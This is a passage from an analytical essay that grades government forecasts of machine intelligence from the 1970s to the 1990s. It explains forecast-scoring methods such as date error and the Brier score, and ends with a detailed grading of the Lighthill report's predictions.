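# How accurate were government technology assessments of machine intelligence from the 1970s to the 1990s?

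## The reports and the outcome they are judged by

Between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, public bodies in Britain, the United States and Japan published assessments of artificial intelligence, which officials often called machine intelligence. The term covered programs that reason like a specialist, programs that handle language and speech, machine vision, and robots that react to their surroundings. In these assessments, advisers told ministers, legislators and research funders what machines could already do, what they would probably do later, and what that would mean for industry, jobs and defence. Most of the dates in the forecasts have now passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

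A technology assessment is an official study of what a technology can do, how it will develop and what effects it will have, written to inform public decisions. The U.S. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) through *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*. The office's basic job was to supply "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. A committee chairman, the office's director or its governing board could request a study. The board included six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The law let the office hire contractors and consult outsiders but barred it from running laboratories. OTA produced about 750 publications in a little over two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

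Two reports matter most here. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) covered robots and other programmable factory machines. A chapter in a broader study of computing research, *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* (1985), covered AI itself.

Other bodies did similar work without such a law. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and its chairman wanted an opinion from outside the field. Lighthill (1973) provided one in the *Lighthill Report* after two months of reading and discussion. He had a precedent in the 1966 ALPAC report, in which a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that large spending on machine translation had produced very little of use.

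Japan's reports came from two efforts. The Science and Technology Agency surveyed experts by questionnaire roughly every five years, starting in 1971. Later rounds include *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, by the agency's policy research institute, NISTEP, and the 1995–96 round, which Kuwahara, Suzuki and colleagues describe in *Results of the Sixth Technology Forecast Survey*. Separately, a committee began studying in 1979 what computers the country would want in the 1990s. The Japan Information Processing Development Centre's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) presents the committee's thinking. *Introduction to the fifth generation* records that the Ministry of International Trade and Industry then announced a national project at a conference in October 1981.

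That announcement prompted several responses. In Britain, the Alvey Committee, under the Department of Industry, reported in October 1982. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, issued a plan called *Strategic Computing* (1983), and a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, produced *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies*. The US Department of Commerce released its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* in August 1994, according to *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995).

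| Year | Document | Sponsor | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Lighthill | Science Research Council, Britain | Guide AI grants | One outside reviewer |
| 1981 | Japan Information Processing Development Centre | The centre itself, ahead of a trade ministry project | Choose computers for the 1990s | Committee study, programme targets |
| 1982 | Alvey Committee | Department of Industry, Britain | Answer Japan's plan | Committee, comparison with a rival |
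| 1983 | *Strategic Computing* | DARPA, US | Build machine intelligence for defence | Military milestones |
| Begun 1983 | Defense Science Board | Department of Defense, US | Find military uses | Expert task force |
| 1984 | Office of Technology Assessment | US Congress | Foresee effects on jobs, work and training | Panel, workshops, 18 case studies |
| 1985 | *Selected Case Studies* | US Congress | Review research in computing | Workshops and literature |
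| 1991 | NISTEP | Science and Technology Agency, Japan | Direct long-term development | Delphi survey |
| 1994 | *Critical Technology Assessment* | US Congress, through Commerce and Defense | Report on a technology vital to arms and trade | Questionnaire, expert advice |
| 1995–96 | Kuwahara and colleagues | Science and Technology Agency, Japan | Direct long-term development | Delphi survey |

A Delphi survey sends a questionnaire to many experts more than once, each time with the group's earlier answers attached so that they can reconsider their own. Several of the other documents are plans as much as studies. DARPA and the Japanese planners described machines they proposed to fund, so they stated their forecasts as targets.

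### The ideas behind the reports

Most AI research in the 1970s and 1980s was symbolic. Programmers wrote facts about the world as symbols and added rules for combining them, which the machine applied to derive conclusions. These were often if-then rules. OTA gave the example of a thermostat, which turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 65 degrees. Such rules are easy to read and run, but somebody has to write one for every condition the machine will encounter.

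An expert system is a program that applies such rules, taken from a human specialist, to a narrow problem. To build one, an interviewer called a knowledge engineer questioned the specialist at length, often uncovering habits of judgement the specialist had never put into words. The engineer then coded those habits as rules and stored the relevant facts with them. *Selected Case Studies* lists the conditions for success in the mid-1980s. The task had to have recognised experts, take them between a few minutes and a few hours, be learnable by novices, and not require common sense. The whole subject had to fit into fewer than about 2,000 rules.

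That ceiling came from the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the possibilities a program must search as its problem gets larger. A program with ten options at each step faces 100,000 possible chains of five steps and ten billion chains of ten. A computer ten times faster can search only one step further in the same time. Lighthill named this effect as the general cause of the field's disappointments, and wrote that in theorem-proving it rapidly cancelled the benefit of better computers. The usual remedy was the heuristic, a rule of thumb from human experience that discards unpromising options. If it leaves two options per step instead of ten, ten steps give only 1,024 chains. But someone must supply that experience for each subject.

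Logic programming built the symbolic approach into the programming language. The programmer states facts ("Ann is Ben's parent", "Ben is Carl's parent") and a rule (a parent's parent is a grandparent), then asks who Carl's grandparent is, and the machine deduces the answer. An ordinary program instead lists operations in order. Many deductions can run at the same time on separate processors, which appealed to the Japanese planners. Their project combined parallel hardware with logic programming, as Ishikawa (1993) explains in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

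Machine vision begins with a camera that turns a scene into a grid of dots. In the mid-1980s the grid was typically 64 by 64 or 256 by 256, and most systems recorded each dot as either black or white. Software looked for edges and textures and compared them with stored outlines of whole objects or with lists of characteristic parts. Shadows and overlapping objects easily caused errors. Engineers therefore simplified the scene by fixing the lighting and sending parts past the camera one at a time, always the same way up.

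A neural network works differently from all of these. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Engineers train the network instead of writing rules for it. They show it examples with known answers, measure its errors and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce them. The method needs a lot of data and computing power, and only a minority of researchers worked on it for most of the period. In 1994, Commerce officials described it as long neglected. Nearly all the leading systems of 2015 and 2026 are neural networks, so most of the assessors were forecasting abilities that would eventually come from a different method than the one they were studying.

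### What machines could do, 1972 to 2026

Judging these forecasts requires dated evidence about the state of the field, and the early evidence comes from the assessors' own descriptions of it at the time. This carries some risk, since a sponsor may describe its field too favorably. The evidence can also be older than the report that contains it. OTA's AI chapter came out in 1985 but drew on a workshop held in October 1983, and the Commerce Department's market figures are for 1993. From 2005 onwards, the evidence comes mainly from public contests and products in ordinary use.

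**Language.** In 1972 machine translation had no commercial value, and programs could handle English only within tiny invented worlds, such as a table-top with coloured blocks. By about 1985 a manager could query a personnel or inventory database by typing questions in English. Translation programs were also in use, but human translators had to finish the rough drafts they produced. Programs for summarising documents were still experimental. The Commerce Department's account of 1993–94 shows only modest improvement, with systems answering English questions from free text as well as from databases.

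By 2005 researchers had largely replaced hand-written grammars with statistics drawn from huge collections of translated text. Free web services gave readers the gist of a foreign page, often in clumsy wording. By 2015 online translation covered dozens of languages, and telephone assistants could handle short requests. As of December 2026, language models hold long conversations, translate fluently between major languages, and write working software from instructions in plain English. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

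**Speech.** Lighthill found success only with very small vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and judged the money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". Around 1985, according to *Selected Case Studies*, no machine could yet follow continuous speech from any speaker with a large vocabulary, and products required pauses between words. About a decade later, *Critical Technology Assessment* describes a manager dictating a letter to a machine, which prints it or sends it across the country. In 2005 dictation software on home computers could transcribe continuous speech, usually after some practice with its owner's voice. In 2015 phones could transcribe a stranger's speech without that practice. In 2026 people hold spoken conversations with AI systems in real time and can have one interpret between two languages.

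**Vision.** By 1972 even printed characters had proved surprisingly hard for machines to read, and Lighthill thought handwriting "completely out of reach". In the mid-1980s factories used machine vision to inspect products, identify parts and guide robots, always in scenes arranged to suit the camera. By 1993 neural networks were sorting fruit at high speed. By 2005 machines were reading handwritten addresses and cheques in volume and finding faces in photographs. In the 2015 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. The winning network missed about 3.6 per cent, while a trained person who tried the task missed about 5 per cent. This narrow test did not show that machines understood pictures as people do. Systems in 2026 also answer open questions about photographs, diagrams and video.

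**Robotics.** Lighthill compared the hand-eye coordination that robot builders were aiming for to what an octopus can learn, and reported that even this had proved formidably difficult to engineer. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, robots in 1984 were well established only in spot welding, spray painting and some materials handling. Outside the factory, robots moved very slowly. A Stanford researcher's cart navigated a simple setting at three to five metres an hour, stopping every metre to analyse an image. In 1994, Commerce officials still listed robotics among the areas where major research remained to be done.

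DARPA then ran two public contests. In October 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, a year after no entrant had got past eight miles. In June 2015 robots attempted eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. The winner completed all eight in under 45 minutes, while several rivals fell over. As of 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. Robots that can do general housework are still rare, and this ability has advanced the most slowly of the six.

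**Games.** Chess was an early test of machine intelligence. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years (Garvey 2018, *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*). Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine, reached master strength in 1983. Chinook, a Canadian program, won the world draughts title in 1994, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2005 chess programs were stronger than any human, but a decent amateur could still beat the best programs at Go, which offers far more moves each turn. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion by five games to none. As of 2026, no person can match the best programs at chess, draughts or Go.

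In 1972, Lighthill could already point to one success in expert reasoning, DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. *Selected Case Studies* reproduces a list of ten representative expert systems from 1983, of which four were in routine use. One laid out computer systems for customers and another interpreted lung-function tests. Most such programs took longer than a competent human, and each was useless outside its own speciality. Use then spread quickly. Commerce officials estimated in 1994 that 70 to 80 per cent of the 500 largest US companies used AI to some degree, though this figure counts a company with one small program the same as a company with many. They also described an Army and Air Force system that cut the time needed to plan aircraft loads from about a week to about an hour.

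By 2005 rule-based programs were mostly part of ordinary business software, and statistical methods did much of the fraud detection and loan scoring. Systems in 2015 were more accurate, but each still did only one job. As of December 2026, a single general model answers specialist questions in law, medicine, engineering and science, and the strongest models have found and proved important new mathematical theorems. They still make mistakes that a careful professional would catch.

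## How an old forecast is scored

Anyone who grades a 1984 forecast in 2026 already knows how things turned out, and that knowledge distorts the grading. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, so correct forecasts look obvious to them and wrong ones look foolish. The bias also changes how people read a forecast. In 1964, forecasters at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. A modern reader takes this to mean the internet, but Luke Muehlhauser points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, that "wide access" could mean thousands of people, millions or billions. The decade in which the forecast came true depends on which number is meant. The best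 defence against hindsight bias is to settle as many grading decisions as possible before looking up the outcome.

### From document to grade

Documents should be chosen for grading without regard to how their forecasts turned out. Anyone can make forecasters look hopeless by quoting Simon and Newell on chess, or brilliant by quoting a lucky hit. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on such selective examples, with optimists listing the hits and pessimists the misses. A fairer method is to pick documents by sponsor, date and subject, then grade whatever forecasts they contain. Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, came fairly close to this. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for qualities such as effort and a serious audience, and registered the study plan in advance. Mullins's team dropped one document because it only cited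 other people's forecasts.

The grader then extracts every claim about the future, including dull and hedged ones. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, turned sentences of the form "if research Z goes well, technology X may be available by 2020" into "technology X will be available by 2020". This makes scoring easier but treats careful and reckless forecasters alike. It is fairer to keep the condition and check whether it was met.

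Extracting predictions also misses developments that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider failing to foresee a technology as serious as making a false prediction, but they did not count such failures. This is a large gap for machine intelligence, because a list of the assessors' claims will not show how little attention most of them paid to neural networks.

The next step is to set a resolution rule, which states before scoring what evidence would make the forecast true or false. Some forecasts hardly need one. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 already contains the quantity, the place and the date. The 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" does need a rule. It was correct if beating the world chess champion is enough, because Deep Blue did that in 1997, but wrong if the machine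 must cope with unfamiliar problems of many kinds.

The rule also has to specify the stage of development at which a technology counts as available. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available once somebody in any technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into experimental use. A stricter rule would require diffusion, the spread into ordinary use, which can come many years later. Forecasters often left the stage unclear, and a grader who picks it after seeing the outcome can usually get whichever answer they want.

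Mullins's team could establish the outcome of only 435 of 761 usable forecasts. The success rates in such a study therefore cover only the forecasts that researchers could check. The team looked for two independent sources for each outcome but settled for one in about 15 per cent of the cases it verified. Some obstacles were mundane. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources counted from age 15. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

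Each forecast gets one of four grades. It is correct if the evidence meets the rule and wrong if it does not. It is partly correct if a separable part of it came true, or if the outcome fell only a little short. It is unscoreable if nobody can write a fair rule for it or find reliable evidence. In *futurist predictions*, Luu did not score the popular trend-watcher John Naisbitt because his predictions were too vague. A vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it leads to the same grade.

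### Measuring the size of the error

A grade does not show how far off a forecast was. For events, the measure is:

date error = year the event happened − year forecast for it

A positive number means the forecast was too early. Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion by 1967 and it came in 1997, so their date error is +30 years. For quantities, the measure is:

ratio error = quantity forecast ÷ quantity later measured

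A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that was twice too high scores 2.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same forecast. In 1978 forecasters expected 55.2 per cent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5 per cent, a ratio error of 0.94, which most people would call close. But Mullins treated it as a forecast of when the rate would reach 55.2 per cent. The rate had reached about that level in 1985, a date error of −5 years. Her rule allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon, here 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 years, so the forecast counted as a failure.

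If one forecast is ten years too early and another is ten years too late, their mean date error is zero, so the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, is useful too. For ratio errors, the geometric mean is better than the ordinary mean because equal and opposite errors cancel out. If one forecast is double the actual value and another is half of it, the ordinary mean of the ratios is 1.25, but the geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1.

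A worse problem is that a date error can be calculated only once the event has happened. Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts were equally likely to be too early and too late, but that calculation leaves out forecasts of events that had not happened when the team checked. Those are the forecasts most likely to have been far too early. The study's expert-opinion forecasts came nearly all from the 1964 RAND report. After the team set aside three with extreme errors, 58 remained, and only 19 of those had a date error. Those 19 events arrived on average about six years sooner than forecast, which makes the experts look pessimistic, but the average excludes the other 39 forecasts. For an event that still hasn't happened, one can at least give a minimum error. A machine forecast for 2000 and still absent in 2026 has a date error of more than +26 years.

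### Forecasts with probabilities

If a forecaster attaches a probability to each claim, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who gives every event a 50 per cent chance always scores 0.25.

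Under this formula, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p = q.

Official assessments of machine intelligence almost never contain such numbers, partly because their writers used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different readers take to mean very different things. Muehlhauser recounts a case from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy seems to have taken it as much more encouraging.

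Officials also had little reason to be more exact. Muehlhauser found that sponsors of long-range forecasts rarely planned to check them, and that nobody involved in the most prominent studies seems to have done so later. The US National Academies describe accuracy as desirable but not necessarily required for a successful forecast. That view has some merit, because a warning can prevent the thing it warns about. But it also gives a committee a reason to prefer wording that all its members can sign over a percentage that somebody could later hold against them.

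### What the forecast has to beat

A high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy. A grader should compare forecasts with a baseline, a simple rule that requires no expertise, and give most credit to forecasters who were right where the baseline was wrong. The natural baseline for a capability is "no change", which assumes that machines still won't be able to do what they can't do now. For a quantity measured over several years, it is "the trend continues". In 1984 the no-change rule would have done well on robots for general housework, which are still rare, and badly on chess.

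Few studies have a convincing baseline. Mullins's team calculated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time, assuming events could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. They reported that every method did better than guessing, although forecasts from expert opinion succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. The team had tested whether each method was demonstrably worse than guessing, and took a failure to show this as evidence that it was better.

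Muehlhauser did not find the 21 per cent figure convincing either, because many of the forecasts were not about timing. In 1975, for example, forecasters described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations had had the same antennas since 1972. The forecast was that they would not change, and they didn't, but the team marked it wrong, with an error of 13 years.

### A worked example: the language of a five-year-old

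*Programmable Automation Technologies*, a chapter in the Office of Technology Assessment's April 1984 report on factory automation, briefly discusses computers and language. It explains that a program could answer typed English questions about a company's sales, but only after programmers had spent weeks or months writing out the possible meanings of the terms. The same program could not answer questions about product design. Speech systems recognised perhaps 100 words, spoken distinctly, usually by a person whose voice had been used to train the system. The chapter says that a general solution, such as one giving a computer "the language understanding capabilities of a 5-year-old child", was "probably at least two decades off".

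This is a lower-bound forecast, a claim that something will not happen before a given date, not a claim about when it will. Its two decades run from April 1984 to April 2004. A reasonable rule is to score the forecast as wrong if, before April 2004, any machine could understand everyday English on ordinary subjects about as well as a five-year-old, and as correct otherwise. The forecast is correct by this rule, because even in 2005 web translation gave only the gist of a page and dictation software turned speech into text without understanding it.

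That grade means less than it seems to. The forecast would have been equally correct whether a machine that could follow any conversation arrived in May 2004, in 2022, in 2100 or never. Only an arrival in the twenty years up to April 2004 could have proved it wrong, and the no-change rule makes the same prediction for those years. The forecast also has no date error, because it contains no date of arrival. Mullins's team often gave negative forecasts an error of zero, as if they had predicted the timing perfectly, which makes cautious forecasters look too accurate. The forecast was still useful advice in 1984, when manufacturers had high hopes for AI, because a reader who believed it would not have planned a factory around such a machine.

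The word "probably" adds uncertainty to the score. For a forecast that came true, the Brier score is 0.16 if "probably" meant 60 per cent and 0.01 if it meant 90 per cent.

The forecast includes no test for understanding, and its score depends a good deal on which test is chosen. The table below shows four possible tests. The last column treats the sentence as a prediction for 2004 itself, as a hurried reader might remember it.

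| Test for "understanding" | When machines passed | Grade for "not before April 2004" | Date error if read as "in 2004" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers typed questions about one database | Before the report came out | Wrong | −20 or lower |
| Handles short spoken requests on everyday matters | Between 2005 and 2015 | Correct | +1 to +11 |
| Converses in writing on almost any everyday subject | About 2022 | Correct | About +18 |
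| Follows a child's everyday instructions in any home and acts on them | Not reliably by December 2026 | Correct | More than +22 |

The database test is unfair to the authors, who had just described such programs and explicitly asked for something general. Written conversation is probably closest to what they had in mind, since they blamed the difficulty on ambiguous wording and on how much a listener must know about the world. By that standard, a prediction for 2004 would be almost two decades too early, which is outside Mullins's allowance of six years either way. The same sentence is correct if it is read as a lower bound.

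### Studies that graded many forecasts at once

Several teams have applied some version of this procedure to large collections. The oldest collection comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) how a panel rated the list. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, collected forecasts from many technical fields for the US Defense Department, and Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Their sample contained 310 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins,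 a member of the same team, later used its method on longer forecasts, many of them about population, energy or the economy.

| Study | Forecasts graded | Judges | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | 8 experts | Average rating of "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Consultancy's analysts | Event within 30% of the time horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
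| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | 10 US Army scientists | Tested, on sale or in experimental use by 2020 | Average score 0.76 out of 1 |
| Mullins | 435, made for 10 or more years ahead | Consultancy's analysts | Event within 30% of the time horizon | About 35% |

The gap between 14 per cent and 0.76 comes at least partly from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted an event that arrived well before its forecast date as a failure, while Kott and Perconti counted it as a full success and accepted a prototype as fulfilment. They also gave partial credit, including half marks. By their alternative counts, 81 per cent of the statements were at least half true, and 89 per cent pointed to a promising line of research. Counting only statements that were more than half true gives 73 per cent. Their judges graded forecasts for 2020 no later than 2018, and Kott and Perconti both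 held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence in their forecasts can be estimated, which is rare. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) noted that Kahn and Wiener expected to agree with about 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to 83 per cent, so they presumably put the main list higher than that. If they gave every item 90 per cent and 45 per cent came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Answering 50 per cent throughout would have given a better score of 0.25. This looks like serious overconfidence, though the judges often disagreed about which innovations had occurred, and nobody had asked other experts in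 1967 how likely the same items seemed.

Comparisons between forecasting methods are even less reliable. Fye and colleagues found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data did best on timing, while expert opinion produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened. Mullins also found numerical trends more accurate, at 48 per cent against 16 per cent for expert opinion, but she found no effect of time horizon. All but one of her expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, so her result may reflect that report more than expert opinion in general. Muehlhauser objects that none of these studies was an experiment. Forecasters using different methods were answering different questions, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in accuracy came from the method. He would prefer an experiment that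 applies several methods to the same questions, but that would take at least ten years to produce an answer.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often. The wording of official reports, including those on machine intelligence, therefore makes them harder to grade, but there is no sign that official forecasters were worse.

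Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but they could not explain why. Albright's panel likewise rated about 80 per cent of the computing and communications forecasts as successful, compared with half or fewer in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright suggested that by 1967 computing already had long, steady trends of rising performance and falling cost, which forecasters could extend.

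This is encouraging for forecasts of computer speed or the number of computers in offices, but much less so for forecasts of machine intelligence. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was "pervasive business use of computers", and Kott and Perconti's list included the wide use of computers on the battlefield. Those forecasts needed more and cheaper machines to come true. A forecast that a machine would understand a child's English needed a method that nobody had yet made work, and in 1984 forecasters had no steady trend in language understanding to extend.

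## One outside reviewer: the Lighthill report

The Lighthill report was an inexpensive assessment of AI by one person with no background in the field. Brian Flowers, who headed Britain's Science Research Council, wrote to James Lighthill in September 1971, and Lighthill finished the report in July 1972. Lighthill held a chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluid flow. Using Lighthill's papers, Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that the job took 39 full days, for which Lighthill charged £491.40.

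Lighthill read the literature, wrote to researchers and talked to some of them. He thanked about fifty people by name but gave hardly any references. He called the report a "highly personal view" and refused to add a summary because he thought the report would help only people who read all of it. The published version left out every comment on particular British research, so outsiders could not check his opinion of the laboratories whose grants were at stake.

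### Why the council wanted an outsider

The council said it wanted an unbiased view, but Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, suggests that it was also troubled by the cost of a computer. The council had helped to fund the creation of Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966, and researchers there now wanted an expensive American machine.

The department's leading scientists had also fallen out. Donald Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots. Richard Gregory, a psychologist, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, wanted computer models of human thought. Gregory left in 1970 and Jim Howe took over his group. Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) attributes the council's invitation to Lighthill to this quarrel.

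The council may have influenced Lighthill's conclusions. Agar found that it gave him a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writing that the council specifically intended to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. But Agar also offers an explanation for Lighthill's harsh verdict that does not depend on the council's wishes. Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems, so he was always likely to be hard on a science of intelligence pursued for its own sake. A serious weakness of using a single outside reviewer is that the sponsor picks him and nobody else's opinions balance his.

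### The argument

Lighthill began by sorting AI into three categories. Advanced automation (A) meant replacing people with machines for particular purposes, such as reading print, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. Computer-based study of the central nervous system (C) meant building models of the brain and mind and comparing them with experimental data. Both had clear aims, and each fitted naturally into another field, A into engineering and C into the life sciences. AI was therefore a single subject only if something connected the two.

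Lighthill called the connecting work category B, for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" for any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job. The category included chess programs and Terry Winograd's program for conversing about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Michie had drawn a very similar diagram for the same council in 1964, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his scheme from it, directly or indirectly.

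Lighthill then argued that the bridge had failed. Robots needed a great deal of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart. After 25 years of effort, chess programs played like a good county club player. General problem-solving programs did badly on actual problems. Lighthill admired Winograd's work but pointed out that a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about a few blocks.

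Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion. Programs overcame it only when programmers built in human knowledge of one narrow subject, so success in one subject did little to help with another. In chess, the program judged positions with a formula that came entirely from human skill, and the computer contributed speed. Even useful automation had to compete with ordinary engineering. A British firm had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft and had convinced the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million times.

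Lighthill concluded that automation and nervous-system studies deserved support, each alongside the field it served, and that the bridging research between them did not unite AI into a single field. His argument is weak where it infers that AI has no general subject from the failure of general methods so far. That follows only if the combinatorial explosion defeats every general method, including those not yet invented. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, called this part of the case "almost an act of faith".

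### Grading the forecasts

Many of the report's best-known lines, including those on the money wasted on speech recognition and machine translation, are judgments of past work rather than forecasts, so they get no grade.

Lighthill also wrote, correctly, that masters easily beat chess programs, and he did not say when this would change. It changed sooner than his tone suggests, since Belle and Deep Blue both appeared within the 25 years he was looking ahead to.

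The table covers Lighthill's claims about the future. Where he gave no date, the period is 1972 to 1997, because he declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. Claims that something is "out of reach" or feasible only on a tiny scale count as forecasts, since a funding council would read them as advice about what to avoid. A statement that something "may" happen, without a firmer claim, cannot be scored.

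| Claim | Period | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general system will learn or organise itself over a large body of knowledge | To 2000 | None did; language models came about two decades later | Correct |
| General-purpose robots will disappoint, with hand-eye skill far below human | To 1997 | Robots for general housework are still rare in 2026 | Correct |
| Winograd's methods will not stretch to a wide range of subjects | To 1997 | Hand-written language programs stayed narrow | Correct |
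| The 1970s are too early for useful tutoring programs that converse | To 1979 | None taught a sizeable subject in ordinary use | Correct |
| Automation will advance fastest through specific problems and detailed knowledge | To 1997 | Expert systems spread through large companies | Correct |
| Practical robots will become part of industrial automation | To 1997 | Factories used them for welding, painting and handling | Correct |
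| Some areas of automation will have no striking success | To 1997 | Robots for varied, unstructured surroundings had none | Correct |
| Factory assembly is among the most promising areas | To 1997 | Machines filled circuit boards in volume; people still did much other assembly | Partly correct |
| Translation programs versatile enough to sell are unlikely | To 1997 | Customers used them, but human translators finished the drafts | Partly correct |
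| Conventional programming can automate cervical-smear analysis | To 1997 | US regulators approved two systems in 1995, for rechecking only; one used neural networks | Partly correct |
| Theorem-proving will gain from studying how mathematicians work | To 1997 | Edinburgh researchers did this, but a general search program got the best-known result, in 1996 | Partly correct |
| Nervous-system models will advance most when tied to psychology and neurobiology | To 1997 | They advanced a lot, but neural networks also spread through engineering | Partly correct |
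| Bridge research will lose prestige and then money | To 1997 | Britain cut back in the 1970s; three governments launched large AI programmes in the early 1980s | Partly correct |
| AI will break up into separate fields | To 1997 | Specialties grew, but AI survived as a field | Wrong |
| Reading handwriting is "completely out of reach" | To 1997 | US banks were using neural networks to read cheques by 1996 | Wrong |
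| Machines can learn words from many speakers only for tiny vocabularies | To 1997 | A program did it with about 1,000 words by 1988 | Wrong |
| Software may never match the brain's power to organise itself | None | "May" fits any outcome | Unscoreable |
| Respect for the brain may make AI forecasts more modest | None | "May, perhaps" fits any outcome | Unscoreable |

Lighthill also deserves credit for rejecting two forecasts. Some respected scientists in the field had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Both forecasts were wrong by decades, and a council that planned around them would have wasted a lot of money.

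His errors on speech and handwriting have a common cause: he applied a real obstacle to one family of methods, the combinatorial explosion, to a different family. He considered the idea that a machine might improve by hearing the same words from more and more people, but thought the combinatorial explosion would limit it to something like the ten digits. Speech recognition later succeeded in roughly this way. Sphinx, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, learned from recordings of about 100 people and could then follow continuous speech from strangers. Such a program adjusts its numbers to fit examples, so it does not have to try every combination of possibilities.

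Lighthill cared most about his forecast that AI would break up, and it is the hardest to grade. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". This was plausible that year, because expert systems were in fashion and each one depended on detailed knowledge of a single subject. But he had predicted that these links to other subjects would "rupture" the unity of AI, and they did not. American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979, and in 1998 the University of Edinburgh merged its AI department with cognitive science and computer science.

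Neural networks also carried an idea from brain research into automation, which Lighthill thought the bridge could not do. He described them in his report as promising models of memory and classification, and placed them under research on the nervous system. By the mid-1990s they had become a general method, and engineers were using them to sort fruit and read cheques. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy, however, argued in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990) that even neural-network learning rested on mathematics and not on observation of real brains.

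### The replies

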